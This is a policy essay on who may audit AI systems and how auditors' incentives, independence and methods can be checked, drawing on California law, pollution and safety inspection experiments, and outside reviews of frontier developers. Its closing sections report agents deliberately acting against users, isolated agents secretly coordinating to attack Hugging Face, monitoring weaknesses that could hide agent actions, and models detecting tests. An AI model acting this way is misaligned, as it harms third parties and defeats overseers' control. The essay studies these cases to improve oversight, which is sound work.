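California is the first American state to regulate who may audit AI, according to Mondaq. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register that auditors must join, and SB 813 creates a higher tier of state-approved IVOs that they may apply to join. Nine days later his executive order N-9-26 brought some of the dates forward:

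| Step | Date in the law | Date under N-9-26 |
|---|---|---|
| State publishes the rules for becoming an IVO | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Register of AI auditors opens | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered people may no longer sell or conduct covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

An audit is covered if it checks controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A red-team test that the manufacturer commissions before buying the payment agent would probably not be covered.

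To register, an auditor gives the state its contact details, any accreditations it holds, and a description of its services and operating procedure. It must keep its reports for at least ten years and show its registration number in its advertisements. People can report misconduct through the register, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. But an auditor can register without anyone having watched it work, so the register is closer to NHS England's list of self-certified suppliers than to accreditation. Some buyers will probably take the registration number as a mark of quality.

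The IVO tier is more like accreditation. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, along with evidence of their competence. The state must consider their technical staff, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. Where practicable, it must also let companies reuse audits that met substantially similar requirements, to avoid duplicated work. Mondaq suggests that work done for ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2 could count, after a gap analysis.

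Neither law requires companies to have an audit, though other laws can, as SB 1119 does for companion chatbots. Under SB 813, the main benefit of a voluntary audit is modest. In court, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that the AI caused harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analysis describes an early version of the bill that offered much more, giving developers civil immunity for harm from a certified model. Immunity would have created plenty of demand for certificates, much of it for lenient ones.

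The voluntary system may not last long. A state report published in November recommends that California license IVOs, require developers to use them, and revoke the licence of any IVO that loses its independence or expertise. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says the IVOs would also give regulators their unredacted findings. The legislature, which returns on 7 December, would have to pass these measures.

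### A licence that depends on how the models turn out

Before California suspends or terminates an IVO's designation, current law requires the state to consider factors that include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. These all concern the IVO's own conduct. The federal FRONTIER Act would also hold IVOs responsible for results, revoking the licence of an IVO that had verified a model with inadequate safeguards. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an IVO that had warned of the weakness could keep its licence only by showing that the developer's failure to make the recommended fix was to blame.

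A little arithmetic shows how this changes an IVO's incentives. Let *p* be the chance, in the IVO's own judgement, that a model's safeguards are inadequate. Let *d* be the chance that anyone would discover this later, *V* the value of the licence, and *b* the business the IVO expects to lose by writing a critical report. An IVO that cared only about money would approve the model when

$$p < \frac{b}{dV}$$

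Suppose the IVO's licence is worth $40 million, a critical report costs it $2 million in lost business, and half of all inadequate safeguards are eventually discovered. The IVO would then approve any model that it thought less than 10% likely to have inadequate safeguards. If only one in 20 were discovered, it would approve any model unless it was certain that the safeguards were inadequate. The threat of losing the licence therefore depends on somebody else looking for the IVO's mistakes, for example by investigating incidents or having a second assessor repeat some of its work. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments for this purpose.

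The same formula can produce too much caution. If the licence were worth $400 million and half of the failures were discovered, the IVO would object to any model with more than a 1% chance of inadequate safeguards. Developers and their customers would bear the cost of the delays, and needless objections are not grounds for revocation under the bill. An IVO could also protect itself by recommending every fix it could think of, hoping one would match whatever later went wrong. Readers would then struggle to pick out the serious recommendations.

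The bill limits this somewhat. A developer has 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. If an IVO listed 60 fixes and the developer accepted 12, the IVO would have to say whether those 12 were sufficient. Regulators could go further by requiring IVOs to rank their recommendations and estimate the risk of ignoring each one.

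Judging an IVO by a single failure is also harsh. If each approval has a 5% chance of being wrong, an IVO that approves 20 models has a 64% chance of at least one mistake. A strict regulator would therefore revoke the licences of good IVOs along with bad ones. If there were only three IVOs, a regulator might not dare to revoke any. Accounting has had the second problem since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 and left four large firms to audit most big companies. A rule like the EU's nine-month grace period would make it easier to revoke a licence when an IVO deserves it.

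The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete. This seems one of the bill's better ideas, because an IVO could otherwise keep using tests that models have learned to recognise.

### Cooling-off periods, income and pay

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires people who have advised a company on its management system to wait at least two years before auditing it. AB 1405 bars an auditor from assigning someone to an audit if that person had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. If an engineer who ran a developer's safety tests leaves in January and joins an auditing firm in March, she can audit other developers immediately, but she can't audit those tests until the following January.

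The rule is much weaker for people going the other way. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law stops them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job there immediately afterwards. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions. American accounting law has a version of this, under which an accounting firm can't audit a listed company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit for that firm within the past year.

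Long cooling-off periods shrink the pool of qualified AI auditors, because many of the people who understand frontier models well learned about them at the companies that need auditing. A rule that only bars people from auditing companies they recently worked for keeps most of these experts available.

Accountants also limit how much a firm can depend on one client. Under their international ethics code, a firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed company or similar client must take extra precautions after two years and must generally give up the audit after five. An AI assessor would find this limit hard to meet, because it would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%. Two assessors that worked only for the very large developers under the FRONTIER Act would need 14 between them. There are probably fewer such developers than that, so a 15% limit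 would require IVOs to find other income, such as government contracts or work for smaller companies.

A ban on pay that depends on results is easier to follow. SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the findings. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for compliance audits. These rules prevent bonuses for clean reports, but evaluators may still want to be hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard much the same from evaluators who want companies to give them access again.

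One way to reduce the pressure is to have someone else choose the auditor. The November report asks California to consider having state officials assign evaluations. Another way is for companies and governments to pay into a common fund. Anthropic and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists support this, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Field experiments in other industries have tested how such changes affect what auditors report.

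Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. It covers the terms on which evaluators work, so a buyer still has to judge their skill at testing. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter that goes further, asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and that companies give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. When several groups evaluate a company's systems, the company gains less by dropping a critical one.

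### Accepting certificates from other countries

Recognition between countries works best when each authority specifies what it will accept and what it will still check. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a manufacturer can have one audit of its quality system instead of up to five. The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States jointly approve and monitor the auditing organisations, but each uses the reports differently:

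| Country | What the regulator accepts | What it still checks itself |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | The report as evidence about the manufacturer's quality system | The application to sell the device |
| Brazil | The report in place of its own factory inspection for higher-risk devices | Registration of the device |
| Canada | The certificate, which it requires for all but the lowest-risk devices | Evidence that the device is safe and effective, where a licence requires it |
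| Japan | The report in place of some on-site inspections | Approval of the device, and other inspections |
| United States | The report in place of routine inspections | Clearance or approval of the device, and inspections prompted by a problem or an application |

The regulators share an audit of how the manufacturer works, but each makes its own decisions about the product. An auditor that finds a serious threat to public health must tell the regulators within five working days, so they don't have to wait for the final report.

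The Common Criteria arrangement goes further, because it covers tests of products such as firewalls and smart cards. More than 30 countries belong to it. Some run schemes that license laboratories and issue certificates, while the others only accept certificates. The Common Criteria define seven levels of evaluation, and members used to accept each other's certificates up to the fourth. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to the second, with an exception for products tested against detailed requirements that members had developed together. Deeper evaluations rely more on the laboratory's judgement, so their results are harder to compare. Members can also refuse a certificate for national security reasons, and governments often assess cryptography themselves.

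AI has no equivalent arrangement between governments. The closest thing is a network of national AI institutes that began in 2024 with ten members, including the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States. Members have run joint tests to compare their methods, and late that year the British and American institutes worked together to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But membership doesn't oblige an institute to accept another's result or to skip its own test.

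The older schemes suggest starting with audits of a developer's security and procedures, and with narrow tests that give the same result in two laboratories. Each country would still decide for itself whether a model is safe enough. Nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework would be very hard to create before the United States has a national one.

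### Different state rules, new assessors and government review

American states could soon define an acceptable auditor in different ways. Illinois will require yearly audits, New York may follow, and California has its register and IVO tier. An audit firm working in all three states might need separate paperwork for each, and a developer might pay for three reports on the same controls. SB 813's provision for reusing similar audits would help only in California. A federal licence could replace the separate rules, but if its standards were weak, states could not set stricter ones.

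Approval schemes also tend to protect existing assessors. Writing procedures and storing ten years of reports is easy for a large accounting firm but may be hard for five specialists in biological risk. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its independence and reporting rules if they meet certain conditions. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract work to specialists, so small groups could take part. But the IVO would remain responsible for their mistakes, so it might prefer well-known subcontractors. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office report to Congress every year on barriers to entry.

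Approving evaluators can take a long time, as the EU found with medical devices. A notified body had approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU later made notified bodies qualify again under tougher rules, but only about 20 had qualified when the rules took effect in May 2021. In 2023 it gave manufacturers of many existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates, partly because there weren't enough notified bodies. California could face the same shortage if it makes audits compulsory soon after it starts approving IVOs.

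The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, its witness said that objective standards for judging AI auditors don't yet exist and warned that a register without them would create distrust. This is a fair criticism of the register but a less convincing reason to wait, since unregistered auditors are already selling their services without such standards.

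Governments could instead do the reviews themselves. Their staff don't depend on developers for contracts, and they can use classified information about weapons that a private firm may never see. The AI Act already has a public market surveillance authority act as the notified body when police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment.

In June, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary federal review of the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that developers would give the government access 30 days before releasing a model to anyone else, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Thirty days is about 21 working days, only slightly more than the 20 that an independent evaluation often needs. Agencies can't use the order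 to make these reviews compulsory.

Government reviewers also have weaknesses. Agencies may struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and an administration that wants its country to lead in AI may not welcome bad news about a leading model. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, capacity and agility. They would add a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke auditors' accreditation.

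Having the state assign private IVOs, as in the November report, seems better than either extreme. It would use private expertise without letting developers choose their examiners. But officials would need to know enough to match each IVO to the right job and to understand the unredacted findings. They would also need several qualified IVOs to choose from, and California has until May to publish the rules for becoming one.

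## Field evidence on inspection frequency and paid auditors

California's November report suggests assigning auditors to AI developers. No state has done this yet, but the Indian state of Gujarat has done it for factory pollution. Starting in 2009, four economists and the state's pollution regulator ran two randomised experiments there. One changed who chose and paid the factories' auditors, and the other more than doubled the number of government inspections. Pollution fell clearly in the first experiment and only slightly, if at all, in the second.

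### Auditors assigned at random and paid from a central pool

Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Under the old system, the factory hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

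The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by visiting unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants in the same places.
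- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), and had put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

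Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report false compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting better auditors. Some false reporting remained, with auditors still putting 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

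Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. Around 30% of factories filed no audit report in a given year, but adjusting for this did not change the main findings about the auditors.

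### What the experiment can't say about each change

The researchers had too few factories to test each of the four changes separately, so they tested them as a package. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether a central pool would work without rechecks, or how much of the improvement came from random assignment. The only evidence on the effect of an individual change concerns the bonus, which began in the second year. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else that changed that year may have caused the rise.

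Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others to work. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a side payment from the factory. Rechecks would be less effective if factories could keep hiring auditors known to be lenient. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

The earlier formula for an IVO's incentives supports this. Random assignment and a central pool reduce the business an IVO loses by writing a critical report, while rechecks raise the chance that somebody discovers a bad approval. In the earlier example, that chance was 5%, and the IVO would approve almost anything. If a second assessor rechecked a random fifth of approvals and caught every mistake among them, the chance would rise to 24%, and the IVO would object to any model it thought more than 21% likely to have inadequate safeguards.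 If assignment by officials also cut the lost business from $2 million to $400,000, that threshold would fall to about 4%.

Rechecking is fairly cheap. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report to one of their funders, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) put the cost at $180 per factory per year, about a fifth of the auditor's fee. Doing the audits properly cost another $400 or so. They used pollution charges from China and Colombia to value the cleaner air and water at $7,275 per factory, but considered the costs and benefits too uncertain to conclude that the scheme made society better off.

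In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that neither the factory nor the regulator chooses the auditor. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require random assignment nationally. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and if the fees are too low, the national system could lose part of what worked in Gujarat.

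The researchers expected less benefit at the largest polluters, whose auditors are mostly nonprofit institutions with reputations to protect. A nonprofit AI evaluator such as METR may likewise have less to gain from leniency than a commercial firm. But it still needs the developer's permission to test unreleased models, and paying it from a central pool doesn't change that. Factories in the experiment had to use the auditor they were assigned, and an AI scheme would need a similar rule requiring developers to give their assigned evaluators access.

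### More inspections of the same factories

For the second experiment, the regulator hired recently retired staff to make extra inspections at randomly chosen factories. The preliminary results in the funder's report cover 961 factories:

| Average per factory | Extra inspections | Usual inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per year | 3.14 | 1.39 |
| Citations for violations | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Warnings of closure | 0.17 | 0.09 |
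| Orders to close | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Water or power cut off | 0.042 | 0.040 |

The extra visits led to many more citations and warnings, but the increase in costly penalties was small enough to be due to chance. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.26 to a rise of 0.06, which is compatible both with no effect and with an effect as large as the new audit system's.

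*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the published analysis, reports a slight increase in compliance and suggests that it wasn't larger because the random visits were poorly targeted. The regulator was already concentrating on the factories it expected to be dirtiest. Those could get ten visits a year, while half of all factories got less than one. The random visits therefore found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own. In simulations based on the experiment, the regulator's targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the regulator's information about pollution was still poor, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

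A regulator that doubled the testing of every AI system would probably waste much of the effort in the same way. Most extra tests should go where the expected harm is greatest, though some random audits are still needed to find systems in the wrong tier.

More frequent testing also does little good if nobody acts on the results. The formula for the cheapest interval assumed that a fault ends once an evaluation finds it. If a developer receives a warning and changes nothing, the harm continues as if the test had missed the fault.

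### One inspection compared with none

Inspections seem to have done more for workplace safety in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it hadn't picked. All were in dangerous industries, and the data ran from 1996 to 2006.

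In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) reported that injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The reduction seemed to last at least five years. The researchers counted compensation claims instead of relying on employers' injury logs, because inspectors often make employers keep better logs, which can make a workplace look more dangerous after a visit. They found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or firms' chances of survival.

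The comparison was not fully random. A U.S. Department of Labor review notes that the researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to choose the comparison group by matching industry, region and size. The review rates the evidence as moderate.

The same researchers later studied 13,251 workplaces in a federal programme, where they knew the results of the lottery. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, serious injuries fell by 3% over four years at the workplaces chosen for inspection, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The effect of an actual inspection was probably larger, because about a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of those not chosen in a given year were inspected within the next three years. Each inspection cost the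 government about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries, which works out to $4,250 per injury prevented.

Neither study shows how often inspectors should return, because both compare being chosen for an inspection with not being chosen. The results in Gujarat and the United States may differ because the inspectors enforced different rules with different penalties, so the three experiments together don't establish that the first visit matters most and later ones add little. The lasting effect in California may also depend on the kind of problem. A saw guard can prevent injuries for years, but the next update may undo a fix to an AI model.

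### Who inspects, and at what time of day

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, when the team was all male, and when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit.

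Nobody rechecked these factories, so the study doesn't show how many violations the auditors missed. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may also differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The finding about payment is more convincing alongside the Gujarat experiment, where rechecks confirmed that auditors paid by the factories were hiding pollution.

The finding about repeat visits is hard to apply to AI, because an evaluator who already knows a developer's systems can work faster and ask better questions. As a compromise, the same organisation could return with at least one new team member, who writes an assessment before seeing the previous report.

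Even the time of an inspection can affect the result. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied about 12,000 food safety inspections in three American states. Each successive inspection in an inspector's day produced about 3% fewer citations than the one before, or about 11% fewer by the fifth. Inspectors also cited fewer violations when a visit risked making them finish late, and more when the previous place they inspected had done badly. These patterns come from ordinary schedules, not an experiment. If the hospital's reviewer always reads the emergency department's notes last, that department may seem safer than it is. Shuffling the notes and spreading them over several days would take little effort and guard against this.

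### PIP and its quality certificate

PIP, the French implant maker mentioned earlier, sold its products across Europe and beyond. In 1997 it hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland as the notified body for its quality system. TÜV later also approved the design file, which specified medical-grade silicone gel. PIP could then give its implants the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the EU.

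For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited eight times between November 1998 and January 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. The founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told French police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV. In March 2010 French government inspectors discovered the industrial gel, and sales stopped. By then hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

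The certificate covered PIP's procedures and the written design. Surgeons and patients reasonably took the CE mark to mean that the implants contained the gel that design specified. A patient sued TÜV, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. The Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to visit unannounced, examine records or test devices, although it had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules.

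More announced visits would have helped little, since PIP could have hidden the gel for 16 visits as easily as for eight. One unannounced visit or a laboratory test of an implant from a hospital's stock could have exposed the gel. The EU now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to manufacturers of such devices at least once every five years.

AI auditors run a similar risk when they test a special copy of a model, which is a good reason to repeat some tests through an ordinary customer account.

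### The Peanut Corporation of America and its "superior" rating

Kellogg bought peanut paste from the Peanut Corporation of America and relied on a private audit of the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia. The *New York Times* reported in March 2009 that the peanut company arranged the date with the auditor's employer, the American Institute of Baking, and paid for the audit. The auditor had less than a day to check a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. He was an expert in fresh produce and didn't know that peanuts readily carry salmonella, and the audit didn't require him to test for it.

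In March 2008 the auditor rated the plant "superior". That autumn people across the United States began falling ill with salmonella, and in January 2009 investigators traced the outbreak to the Blakely plant. It sickened 714 people and may have contributed to nine deaths. The company had repeatedly shipped products after its own tests found salmonella. Its owner, Stewart Parnell, later received a 28-year prison sentence.

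The rating was based on what an auditor could see of the plant and its paperwork during one announced visit, but Kellogg treated it as evidence that the paste was safe. Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to two of the supplier's plants, in 2002 and 2006, and declined to buy from either. Kellogg avoided paying for a similar inspection by relying on the outside audit, but the recall cost it tens of millions of dollars.

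Of the seven questions for judging outside evidence, the audit failed those about the claim, the method, and the assessor's competence and independence. Changing who paid would have fixed only part of this. Even a well-paid auditor whom officials had assigned at random might not have tested for salmonella. Rechecks in which a laboratory sampled the finished paste would have been more likely to detect it.

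### What carries over to AI

Assessors of AI face similar temptations to the auditors in Gujarat, and some of the remedies should work for them too. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on the quality of audits.

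People could copy the Gujarat scheme almost directly for systems whose mistakes they can measure afterwards. The 50 hospitals that share an audit of their AI scribe could pay into a pool, and an outsider could draw the auditor at random from a list of qualified firms. A second team could check a random fifth of the notes the auditor had graded against the recordings and grade them again, and the auditor's fee could depend on how closely the two sets of grades agreed. For the payment agent, the second team could use bank records, which eventually show which payments went to the wrong account.

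The most serious risks from the in-house frontier model can't be checked the way an engineering college could check a chimney, by returning ten days later to take another reading. No later measurement can show whether the model would have helped a terrorist make a weapon, and if it did help one, the discovery would come too late. Waiting to see what happens is also a poor way to judge an assessor. An assessor that approves 20 models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, has an 82% chance of a clean record. A careless assessor whose approvals are twice as risky still has a 67% chance.

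Having a second evaluator repeat the first one's tests would expose invented results or sloppy work. But the two may agree only because both used the same weak prompts, or because the model detected that it was being tested both times. A bonus for matching the recheck could make this worse by rewarding evaluators for using the same methods as everyone else. Paying extra for any confirmed problem that the other evaluator missed would be safer.

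Duflo and colleagues discuss another method, from the economist David Rahman, that suits AI better than factories. An employer can secretly add $20 to a cash register and see whether the cashier reports the surplus. In Gujarat this would have meant asking factories to pollute more, which the researchers considered impractical. With AI, a developer or regulator can train a copy of a model to have a dangerous ability or a hidden goal, mix it with ordinary copies, and count how many assessors find the flaw. Because the tester already knows which copy is flawed, it can learn which assessors are competent without waiting for harm to occur. The count will overstate the assessors' skill if planted flaws are easier to find than those that arise by accident in training.

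## What outside evaluators of frontier models have been able to check

People who want to check a frontier model depend on the developer for the model, the records and often the computing power, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat could send their own staff to a factory to measure its smoke. Outside evidence on these models now comes mainly from tests before release, reviews of a company's own risk report, investigations after an incident, and evaluators who work inside the company.

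### Tests before release and reviews of risk reports

Tests before release are usually short. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, and Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. A regulator can rely on such a test when it finds a dangerous ability, but when it finds none, the model may still be able to do more than the test showed.

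A review of a risk report can take longer, because the model may already be in use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but could have analysed some of it further. METR saw unredacted versions of both risk reports.

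METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk could still have been low, since METR was judging the argument. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

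METR then reviewed two sections of the August Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the danger of models pursuing the wrong goals where the stakes are high. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz says the reviewers questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

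METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covers. In the earlier example of 81-fold growth, a fourfold safety margin would have lasted only a few days longer than those 113 days.

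The data came from a wider study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

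McCandlish's second reason is serious, but readers still can't follow the argument from the evidence to the conclusion. A regulator could reasonably use METR's headline estimate, that progress had roughly doubled, to justify more frequent tests. It should ask for the unredacted version before relying on METR's account of the causes.

Some evaluators have also seen models that a company uses only internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use in-house. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. This is good evidence that the problem exists at the companies building these models, but not of how common it is. Establishing that would require knowing how many tasks the agents did and how many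 incidents nobody noticed.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

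OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, and OpenAI later supplied nearly 1,200 from a simpler and broader search. To find out how much was still missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Any auditor who receives records from a company could use this method. To hide something, the company would then have to remove it from two sets of records without leaving a mismatch.

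The investigators could answer only seven questions, within dates that OpenAI set. They did not assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were. They also could not run the research model themselves.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although some of the attackers had run on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

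A regulator can rely on this investigation for what the agents did that week, but would need other evidence that it won't happen again. The investigation shows customers of GPT-5.6 Sol that the model can join in an attack like this when the filters that normally block hacking are off, as they were for these tests. The investigators thought those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside their scope.

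That summer METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine the system it uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden some of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

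| Assessment | What it covered | Time and access | Developer's control over publication | What others can rely on it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument | Models in the August Risk Report | Internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact, but redacted nothing | An expert opinion on the reasoning |
| Study of Anthropic's pace | Research up to October, including unreleased models | About 11 weeks of access to data, plus interviews | Redacted most of the key evidence, which METR could disclose | A rough estimate of how fast capabilities are growing |
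| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI's agents, mainly from 7 to 13 July | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, nine researchers to question | Could redact, but METR could say whether anything important was missing | What the agents did |
| Pilot review of monitoring | OpenAI's system as of 21 July | Three weeks with code, documents and some staff | Summary only, and the evaluators could not disclose redactions | That the weaknesses existed in July |

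These are useful to a regulator worried about an in-house frontier model, or to a buyer who wants to know how a developer behaves when something goes wrong, but none of them would help the hospital decide whether its scribe leaves out allergies.

### When Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed

Anthropic could have published its August report without outside review, because its policy requires that review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

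A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of automation, so that it seems likely to accelerate further. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version can't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right.

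The second condition gives Anthropic a reason to publish more, since a fuller report doesn't need a reviewer. The first is weaker because it depends on the company's own conclusion, so a developer that underestimates its models can also skip the review that might have corrected the error. A safer rule would require a review whenever a model comes within a set distance of the threshold, or whenever the previous reviewer thought the model might have crossed it.

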